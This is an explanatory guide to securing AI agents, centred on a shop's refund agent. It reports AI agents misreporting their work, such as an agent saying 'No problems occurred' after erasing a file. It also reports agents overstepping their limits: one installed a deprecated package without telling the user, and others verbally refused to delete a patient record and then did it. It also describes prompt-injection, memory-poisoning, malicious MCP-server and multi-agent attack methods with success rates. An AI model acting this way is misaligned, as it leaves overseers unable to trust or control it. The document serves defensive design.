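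Finally, the reviewer has to be able to reject an action without having to redo the agent's work. If rejecting a refund means writing the whole reply by hand, a busy employee has a reason to approve the refund. The harness should send the reviewer's reason back to the agent, as it does when a rule blocks an action, so that the agent can revise its draft. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either one action or the whole approach. The shop's employee might have one button for "wrong amount" and another for "this customer isn't entitled to a refund". Asking for approval early also helps. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end.

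### How people respond to repeated requests

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier post. Even careful users could approve this many, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were harmful. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, which suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about one command.

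Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 people for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. Participants refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the same test, auto mode's judge blocked 89% of the commands.

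The human reviewers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the judge missed. Having them check the commands the judge allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Reviewers who saw only cases where the judge's verdict was uncertain might do better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making auto mode the default. The participants were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

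People did much better in Yan's experiment, also from August 2026. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. This was probably higher than Anthropic's 13.6% because Yan's requests described each action in plain language, the session was too short to cause much fatigue, and unwanted actions were common. In Anthropic's study, participants had to notice a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

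Yan also had some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. They felt as much in control as the participants who were asked to approve every action. Yan's data can't explain why they approved more, but the result suggests that designers shouldn't treat "ask" as a safe default.

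### An example of reviewer load

Suppose the shop makes an employee approve the agent's actions. The following figures are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- The shop receives 250 emails a day, and each leads to a lookup, a refund and a reply. If the agent asks about everything, it makes 750 requests.
- One employee reviews them in a single session, and the harmful ones are spread evenly through it.
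- A hurried review takes eight seconds, about the average for Yan's participants who approved every action.
- A hurried reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, like Anthropic's testers.
- A careful review takes two minutes and catches 80%. This last figure is a guess.

For *n* requests, where *n* is at least 50, a hurried reviewer catches this share of the harmful actions:

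(50 × 17% + (*n* − 50) × 5%) / *n*

| What the agent asks about | Requests | Time per request | Total time | Harmful actions missed among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 750 | 8 seconds | 100 minutes | 94% |
| Every refund | 250 | 8 seconds | 33 minutes | 93% |
| Large refunds and doubtful claims | 40 | 8 seconds | 5 minutes | 83% |
| Large refunds and doubtful claims | 40 | 2 minutes | 80 minutes | 20% |

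Reviewing 40 requests carefully takes less time than rushing through 750, but the employee never sees the other 710. Careful review still stops more harm than rushing if the 40 include at least about 7% of the day's harmful actions. If the employee caught only 17% of the harmful actions among the 40, those requests would have to include about a third of the day's total. The choice of which requests to review therefore matters a great deal. The shop can base it on amounts, its payment rules and a model judge that flags similar claims.

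### Ways to reverse an action

| Method | How the shop might use it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent saves a reply and an employee sends it | Someone has to read it |
| Trial run | The payment software lists the refunds it would make, without paying them | An order may change before the real run |
| Staged change | The agent corrects a copy of the order notes, and staff apply the corrections | Someone may edit the original in the meantime |
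| Delayed deletion | A deleted case stays recoverable for 30 days | The shop keeps personal data for longer |
| Compensating transaction | Staff invoice a customer who received two refunds | The customer may not pay |
| Spending limit | The software stops refunds at $1,000 a day | It caps the loss but recovers nothing |
| Separate backup | Another system copies the order database every night | Changes since the last copy are lost |

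A compensating transaction is an action that offsets an earlier one that has already taken effect. If a task has several steps, the harness has to offset them in reverse order. For example, if the agent cancels a sale, orders a replacement and then finds that the courier won't deliver it, the harness should cancel the replacement before restoring the sale. The designer has to write these reversals before giving the agent the tools, because an agent that improvises a repair can make things worse.

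Staging can also reduce the number of approval requests. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between a coding agent and the computer's files.

1. When the agent changes, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own version.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method.
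3. At the end, the user reviews all the changes together and applies or discards them. The agent can't apply them itself.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but YoloFS still held them for the user to approve or reject. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions. Users can still approve a bad change at the end, but they see its effects on their files instead of a command.

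Developers often rely on the version-control tool git to undo an agent's changes. Git can restore only the files it tracks, which often exclude the most sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. A backup is safer if a different account makes it and the agent has no credential that can change it. PocketOS lacked such a backup. The shop should also practise restoring its backup, since an untested copy may be incomplete.

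None of these methods can undo a disclosure. Once the agent has put a secret in its context, the model's supplier may have a copy, and once a stranger has read a buyer's address, the shop can't take it back. Changing a leaked password prevents further use but doesn't recover what someone has already copied. YoloFS therefore asks for approval before the agent reads sensitive files, although it lets most changes go ahead. Sent messages can't be undone either, because a correction doesn't make the customer forget the first email, but the shop can hold messages in an outbox for a while before they go out.

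Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People are more likely to report serious losses than files they restored quickly, so the true proportion of permanent losses is probably lower.

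### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of the reality competition *The Challenge* weeks before its premiere. An AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

The agent's role is disputed. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) attributes the claim to unnamed sources who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI being involved. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said that no "independently acting" agent was responsible, which left open whether someone had been using an AI tool.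 Later that day, TV4 said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff declined to comment.

This is therefore not a confirmed agent accident. The accounts agree that the raw footage survived but the backup of the edit failed, so the season had to be edited again from the beginning, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Lindqvist called the failed backup the main problem. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent deleted it.

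### Mistakes in asking for approval

Asking for approval of every action encourages people to turn the approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking.

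Another mistake is to give standing permission for a whole class of actions. Zhong and colleagues show a request from Codex to replace one word in one file, with an option to stop asking about that editing command, which would also have allowed edits to other files. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules.

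Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't turn it into a permanent preference. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. For instance, if an employee keeps approving messages to the same courier, the harness could offer to stop asking about that courier while still asking about new recipients. An expiry date would limit the damage if the employee accepted without thinking.

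Developers also let the agent write the approval request. An agent that has misunderstood an order will describe it wrongly, and a manipulated agent may write whatever the attacker wants the employee to believe. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, an agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. The harness should build the request from the tool call and the shop's own records. It can also show the agent's explanation below the facts, labelled as such.

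### Protection or blame

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* takes the 93% approval rate as a sign that human approval is no longer a meaningful safeguard. If so, an approval may mainly record that the user allowed the action. In Yan's experiment, participants had personally approved most of the unwanted actions that went through, so a log would make those actions look like their own decisions. Zhong and colleagues list the user among the causes of misuse, but they trace the failure to excessive and uninformative requests, which the user didn't design.

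The evidence doesn't support abandoning human approval altogether. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the unwanted actions when they had to judge each action, and Claude Code users often reject plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when the agent's work involves other teams, such as reviewing a colleague's code.

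Human approval protects people when the reviewer has a realistic chance of spotting the mistake. Designers can measure that chance by mixing in test requests that contain known mistakes. If an employee at a shop approves a bad refund after 200 hurried reviews, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided to send her that many. The shop should make that person responsible for the approval step and judge the step by how many bad refunds get through.

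## Connecting memory, other agents and outside components

In the designs so far, the refund agent starts each case with only the shop's instructions, one order and one email, so text planted in one case can't reach the next. The shop might later want the agent to remember past cases, pass photographs to a second agent, and use another company's parcel-tracking tool. Each connection lets text from one source influence unrelated work.

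### How a planted memory affects later sessions

An agent's memory is text that software saves from one session and adds to the context of later ones. Suppose a customer's email wrongly says that loyalty members have 60 days to return an item, and the memory software saves this as a note. A week later, another customer writes that she is a loyalty member, and the software retrieves the note. The payment rules would still block a refund on day 50, but the agent might draft a reply promising one, and the employee who reviews the draft wouldn't see where the claim came from. This can happen without an attack, since the first customer may have been mistaken.

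In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attacks of this kind. They hid instructions in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and used 700 pairings of a document with a false memory about the user. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 15 of the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved a false memory, the assistant took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.

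The memory software matters as well as the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) joined tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark into sequences of sessions. They planted one instruction in a tool result during the first session and didn't interfere again. The following results are for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences. For the last column, another model had improved the planted text through trial and error.

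| Memory system | What it stores | Sequences with a later harmful action, simple text | Same, improved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of past sessions | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations between things | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 15% | 40% |

Four of the systems almost always saved some form of the simple text, so most of the differences arose later. Graphiti retrieved it in only a third of later sessions because its searches return short facts instead of whole records. Mem0 saved it less often, in 61% of sequences. When an agent acted on the planted text, the software could also save a record of that action, which then worked as a second copy. Deleting the original entry may therefore not be enough to remove the text.

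These sequences began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, 45% of sequences still contained at least one harmful action. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) likewise warns that an earlier attack's success rate of over 95% came from largely idealised settings.

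Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for commercial reasons. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The prompts contained instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. These figures don't measure how often the prompts worked.

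### Designing a safer memory

The most effective measure is to stop software from automatically saving anything based on untrusted content. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that entries from tool results and other agents corrupted behaviour more often than entries from users' own messages. When the shop closes a case, ordinary code can save the order number, the reason chosen from the list, the amount and the date. The agent then can't remember useful details from emails, such as a customer being unable to take phone calls, unless an employee adds them.

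If the shop does save free text, each entry needs a label recording its source and date, so that later sessions can still treat a note from an email as untrusted. Any entry based on that note should carry the same label. Staff who discover a planted note can then find the entries based on it too.

If each customer has a separate memory store, a false claim about loyalty members can influence only the cases of the customer who made it, though she can still plant a note that benefits herself. Separate stores also keep one customer's details out of another's reply. The harness should choose the store from the order it has fixed for the case, because a search across all customers could return anyone's notes.

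Expiry dates remove wrong entries even if nobody has noticed the errors. The shop might delete case notes after 90 days. A copy should keep the original's expiry date so that repeated copying doesn't extend the deadline.

All these measures make memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving more text helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that little work specifically addresses defences, and in the review by Hossain and colleagues, papers on attacks against agents outnumber papers on defences by 3.9 to 1. The case for these measures therefore rests mainly on how memory works, not on measured reductions in harm.

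### How rules disappear in long sessions

An agent can also lose text that it needs. Like Codex, many harnesses condense the older part of a long session into a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a lot of ordinary work and then a request that went against the rule. Seven models never broke a rule while the full text was in context, but did so 30% of the time after compaction. Across the tests with compaction, including some with attacks on the summary, models never broke the rule when the summary kept it and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out.

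Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules such as spending limits, but by only six for general safety norms that the models had already learned in training. A shop's 30-day limit is a company-specific rule. Rules in the system message remained because harnesses usually preserve that message, but rules in user instructions, memory or tool results often disappeared.

Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so rates in ordinary use may be lower. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints. The summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work or what not to do as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. An agent can work out what it is building from the code it has already written, but the code doesn't show what the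 user prohibited.

Safety can also break down without compaction. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe "safety drift", in which an agent refuses a harmful request and then starts to carry it out. They asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six objected in words, but four of those six then acted in ways the test scored as unsafe. In one run, the agent called the deletion unethical, read the database several times and then wrote code to remove the record.

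This case study is weak evidence about long sessions. It used four tasks, older models such as GPT-4o, and a limit of ten turns, and it didn't repeat runs to measure chance variation. The scoring rule allowed no tool calls on harmful tasks, so even reading a file could count against a model. The study does show that a written refusal doesn't stop the loop. Chen's experiment is better evidence that rules erode, because it compares the same requests with and without the rule in context.

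If code enforces a rule at the payment check, summarizing the context can't remove it. If a rule has to remain as text, the harness can store it separately and add it back word for word after each compaction. This eliminated violations in Chen's main test and added only about 47 tokens. But a fake operator message saying that the rule no longer applied still succeeded 17% of the time, or 10% after Chen labelled the rule as one that messages couldn't override. The harness can also end the task when the agent refuses it, so the loop stops.

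### Delegating with shrinking authority

An agent that starts a sub-agent should give it only a subset of its own permissions, for one task and a limited time. Passing on the parent's credentials is easiest, but an attacker who manipulates the sub-agent with a malicious photograph then gains all of the parent's access.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) turns this into a rule that code can check. If *P* is the parent's grant and *C* is the sub-agent's, then

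operations(*C*) ⊆ operations(*P*)

and the same must hold for the types of data and the destinations. The purpose of *C* must fall within the purpose of *P*, and *C* must allow fewer further levels of delegation. Suppose the agent handling the cracked kettle asks a sub-agent to examine the customer's photographs.

| | Parent agent | Photograph sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resolve the case for order 4417 | Classify the damage for that case |
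| Data | The order, the email and its attachments | The photographs |
| Operations | Read, propose a refund, draft a reply, delegate | Read and return a result |
| Destinations | The case file and the employee's queue | The case file |
| Further levels of delegation | 1 | 0 |
| Expires | When the case closes | After two minutes |

The subset rule holds only if the parent also has the "return a result" operation, even if it rarely uses it. The harness, not the parent's model, must create and check the grant, because a manipulated parent might request too much.

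Recording who delegated to whom isn't enough to limit access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that standard OAuth token exchange can record a chain of delegation without narrowing access at each step. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the grant it passes on. Before an action, the software checks every grant in the chain, including whether anyone has revoked it, so if the shop revokes the parent's grant, the sub-agent's grant stops working too. This matters because sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after their supervisor has stopped, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains.

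Giving each sub-agent only a subset of permissions doesn't prevent dangerous combinations. If one sub-agent can read customer records and message another that can send email, the two can together leak the records, even if each stays within its own permissions.

### Messages from other agents

A message from another agent can contain text that an outsider wrote. If the photograph sub-agent reads "approve a full refund" in an image, it may repeat those words in its report. The parent agent should treat the report as untrusted, even though it comes from inside the system.

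Developers often don't build this in. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), a Russian news report, the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated such attacks on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and others. One agent passed a malicious instruction to the next as ordinary work, and the receiving agent carried out a request it might have refused from an outsider. Google's database tool had a flaw, with a severity of 8 out of 10, that let it follow redirects to internal addresses. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the addresses the tool could reach, regardless of who sends the request.

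Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. The photograph sub-agent might return only "cracked", "intact" or "unclear", like the refund agent's list of reasons. Fixed fields also reveal missing information. In Reid and colleagues' example, a travel assistant asks a booking agent in free text for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent wrongly assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. On a form, empty fields for airport and cabin class would have prompted a question. Fixed fields can still contain a wrong answer, so the receiving agent shouldn't treat "cracked" as permission to pay.

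### How errors spread and what stops them

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how one false statement spreads through six frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They put an outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five frameworks, every agent did, even in set-ups where one agent reviewed the others' work. This is close to a worst case, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. But false claims in ordinary messages also spread widely when the attacker added a phrase such as "per company policy". These attacks succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks.

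A simplified version of the paper's model explains why. Suppose each agent receives messages from *k* others, an error passes along each connection with probability β per round, and an agent drops it with probability δ. While few agents have the error, it tends to grow if

*k*β > δ

For agents that all talk to one another, the researchers estimated a spread rate (β) of 0.37 for errors and a correction rate (δ) of 0.025, so errors spread much more easily than agents corrected them. A designer can lower β by blocking unconfirmed claims and raise δ by making agents check facts against the original records. Xie and colleagues built a layer that compares each claim with confirmed ones and returns contradictory claims to the sender. The layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

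Agents are often poor checks on each other's work. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents treated the file as evidence that the list existed. Four agents, from more than one company, spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who had created the file, and from what source, might have prevented this.

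Many failures happen without any false information. Reid and colleagues cite another study in which about a third of multi-agent failures came from poor coordination, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Splitting a job among agents therefore adds risk even when nobody attacks them. The shop's photograph check could be a single call to a model with no tools, which would remove the need for delegation.

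Several limits stop a failure from growing, and the harness has to enforce them:

- **Depth:** if each agent can start five others, three levels of delegation allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. One level allows six.
- **Loops:** two agents can send each other questions forever without starting a new agent, so each case needs a cap on messages. The harness can also stop an agent that repeats the same tool call. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an agent calculated an average correctly and then recalculated it until it ran out of turns.
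- **Spending:** a sub-agent's budget should come out of its parent's. If a case starts with $2, all its agents together can't spend more than $2.

When an agent reaches a limit, the harness should pass the case to an employee instead of accepting whatever answer the agents have so far. A low limit will interrupt some legitimate long tasks.

A central coordinator that sees all the data and controls every agent makes these failures worse. Delegation Risk Framework's *Anti-patterns and Common Mistakes* calls this a "God Coordinator" and recommends splitting up its role. In Xie and colleagues' tests of two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started in that agent reached every other agent, while one that started in an ordinary worker reached only 10–16% of agents because it had to pass through the centre to spread. The centre can contain errors if it checks what passes through it.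 The shop can do this with ordinary code that has fixed routes and fields, so that no single model has access to everything.

### Tool servers and malicious add-ons

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and input fields. Because the harness adds the whole list to the context, a hostile description can influence how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the tool being described.

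Scanning for malicious code can miss prompt injection and hostile tool descriptions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a 2026 study by the security firm OX Security. Among the MCP servers that OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or hostile tool descriptions, while 16% ran code during installation or loading. For agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, the figures were 26% and zero.

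A tool can also change after someone has approved it. In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found that a package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying users' emails to its developer. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that the developer took the code from a genuine project by the email company Postmark and published it under the same name. The copying began with version 1.0.16, when the developer added a line that put an extra address in the BCC field. People were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. The developer deleted the package from the npm registry after Koi made contact, but installed copies kept working.

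A limit on recipients, enforced outside the package, would have prevented this, but an egress allowlist probably would not have, because a BCC copy leaves through the same email service as the original message. Attackers used a similar method in 2026 on a registry of agent skills. They copied popular skills, waited for people to install the copies and then added instructions to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installations.

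Designers have three main defences, and each has gaps.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning: the harness loads only the exact code and descriptions that staff approved | Unnoticed changes, such as postmark-mcp's version 1.0.16 | Anything malicious in the approved version |
| Signing: the harness checks a cryptographic signature from the expected publisher | Impostors and tampering | A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key |
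| Review: someone reads the code and descriptions before approval and after each change | Hostile content that the reviewer recognises | Well-hidden content, and code that the reviewer can't see |

Pinning alone would often fail, because 82% of the malicious components in OX's study were malicious in the first version that the researchers saw. It also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates regularly. OX found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own computers. A customer can pin the descriptions of such a server but can't verify its code, so the shop should give it only data whose leak would do little harm. For parcel tracking, that might be the tracking number without the buyer's name.

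MCP servers need review even when a marketplace lists them. According to Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026), OX submitted a harmless test version of a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. OX also objected that MCP's method for starting a local server runs whatever command the configuration contains, even if no server starts. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic, which created the protocol, called this expected behaviour because the user must approve the configuration change. Whichever side is right, a designer should treat adding a server like installing a program.

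Some developers let agents find and install their own tools during a task, which removes the chance to review them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on coding sessions that involved outdated servers. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package name from its training data. One of the servers, which controls a web browser, has a flaw that lets a prompt injection run any command on the developer's computer. Its maintainers stopped supporting it in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw. Telling the agent to check packages before installing them may not help. In one session, an agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated and installed it anyway without telling the user.

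The harness should instead load tools only from a list that staff have approved. The refund agent needs few tools, so this is almost no trouble for the shop. A coding agent's users may want new tools every week. Its designer could let them try unreviewed tools in a sandbox with no credentials or private data, and require a review before those tools can access anything else.

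## Testing the boundaries and responding when one fails

The shop's payment rules, sandbox, approval queue and limits on memory and delegation may all contain mistakes. The shop needs to look for these mistakes before it opens the system to customers, and plan for the ones it misses.

### Testing a limit that must always hold

Most tests of agents measure average behaviour, such as the share of refund emails the agent handles correctly. A boundary needs a stricter test because the shop relies on it every time. The tester states a property that must hold in every case, such as "whatever the agent requests, total refunds on an order never exceed its price", and then looks for a counterexample. One counterexample means the boundary is broken, however well the agent scores on average.

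The test works best without the model. Suppose a programmer forgets the price check, and the model outputs a refund request that is too large once in 1,000 emails. A test with 100 emails has about a 90% chance of missing the error. The tester can instead replace the model with a short program that sends the harness the worst tool calls the tester can think of, such as refunds above the price, negative amounts, two requests at the same moment, and the same request again after a timeout. A refund above the price exposes the missing check immediately. This method also prepares the shop for an attacker who fully controls the model's output.

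A refund tool that rejects everything would pass all these tests, so the tester also has to confirm that legitimate refunds go through. The shop should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or the configuration. Ghosh and colleagues warn that such updates can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after someone completes it.

### Four measures to report together

The shop still has to measure how the model behaves, because no fixed rule can decide whether a kettle was really cracked. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), recommends measuring and reporting trustworthiness directly instead of inferring it from task success. For the refund agent, four measures cover most of what matters.

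| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide if reported alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Legitimate tasks completed correctly, divided by legitimate tasks attempted | An agent can complete a refund and also leak an address |
| Harmful-action rate | Runs with a harmful action, divided by all runs without an attack | An agent that does nothing scores zero |
| Attack success | Attacks that achieve their goal, divided by attacks attempted | The result depends on how good the attacks were |
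| Wrongly blocked actions | Legitimate actions blocked, divided by legitimate actions requested | A system with no checks scores zero |

A new filter might halve the success rate of attacks but also block a fifth of legitimate refunds, and the shop would see this trade-off only if it measured both. The report should also state the unit for each rate, such as per email or per step. If four emails in 1,000 each lead to one harmful action, and the agent takes four steps per email, the rate is 0.4% per email but 0.1% per step.

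### What a clean test can show

Suppose the agent handles 300 test emails without a harmful action. If the true chance of one is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a result this good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is

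*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the true rate could therefore still be about 1%.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions this would allow at 250 emails a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7 or 8 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 or 3 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 4 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 40 days |

One harmful action in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Repeating the same emails adds less evidence than testing new ones. If 300 clean runs are 60 emails tried five times each, and the agent tends to treat an email the same way every time, the evidence is closer to that from 60 clean runs, with a bound of 5%.

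The bound also assumes that future emails will resemble the test emails. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption by searching for a wording that works and then sending it repeatedly. Suppose only one wording in 10,000 fools the agent. A test of 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every email and might succeed every time. This is why CAISI's new attacks on AgentDojo succeeded far more often than the existing ones against the same model.

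Running more trials with the same attacks can't solve this problem. Ghosh and colleagues treat the result of a fixed set of attacks as an upper limit on a system's security, since the attacks can reveal weaknesses but can't prove there are none. A report is more useful if it includes how skilled the attackers were, what they knew, how many attempts they made and how well their best attack worked. Even if the result is good, the shop should rely mainly on the limits it tested without the model.

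### Hazard analysis for whole systems

Testers can check only the properties they have thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding the ones they have missed, and it grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen when no component has failed. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect landing, and its software was supposed to shut down the engines on touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal, which engineers expected but hadn't included in the software's requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though both it and the sensors worked as designed.

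STPA treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps, which Thomas (2020) sets out:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. Identify control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each one could happen.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe.

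| Problem | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | The agent never passes a valid claim to the employee |
| Someone gives an unsafe command | The agent requests a refund on an item the customer has kept |
| The command comes too early or too late | The agent pays just before an employee's phone refund appears in the records |
| The action stops too soon or continues too long | Access for a product recall stays open after the recall ends |

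The fourth step often shows that a controller had an incorrect understanding of the process. In the phone refund example, the agent and the employee each made a correct decision based on the records they had seen. The shop's tool-by-tool hazard table could easily miss this problem, but STPA also includes the employee, the payment service and the person who updates the rules.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA identified every scenario the others did and many more, at a lower cost. They helped develop STPA, so this isn't an independent assessment. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, likewise found that STPA could identify causes that an unstructured analysis of advanced AI might miss.

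STPA has also produced rules for a language-model agent. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted it to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent mentions it to colleagues when it moves a meeting. No attacker is involved. The analysis starts with what the user and the other attendees value, and turns each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy, while the attendees could miss a change of time. These losses lead to two rules that software can enforce:

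- Event details are private to anyone who isn't attending, and an email must not contain anything private from its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must immediately email each attendee.

The first rule protects the appointment even if no model classifies it as sensitive. The second covers an action the agent fails to take, which a check that only blocks actions would miss.

Doshi and colleagues then described the system in Alloy, a language for formal models, and had software examine every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent move meetings and notify people. This check covers only a model of the system, so a programmer could still introduce a bug when building the real one. The rules also depend on correct labels for private data and for what each tool can do.

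Safety analysis tools can have hazards too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards included a model call that the tool never logged and a report that went out by email despite unresolved errors. Anyone who uses a model to write the shop's hazard analysis should keep a record of each call and review the result.

### Testing parts and the whole

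An end-to-end test can show that an attack failed without showing why. In November 2025, Ghosh and colleagues published a framework that addresses this problem and tried it on an NVIDIA research assistant. The assistant searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. If a tester plants a malicious document and the report is clean, the model may have resisted the attack, or the search may never have retrieved the document.

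The framework uses "probes" to distinguish between these explanations. An injection probe inserts hostile text at a chosen point, such as between the search and the first summary. Evaluation probes then measure the attack's effect at several later points, on a scale from 0 to 1. This lets testers examine one component while the rest of the system is running.

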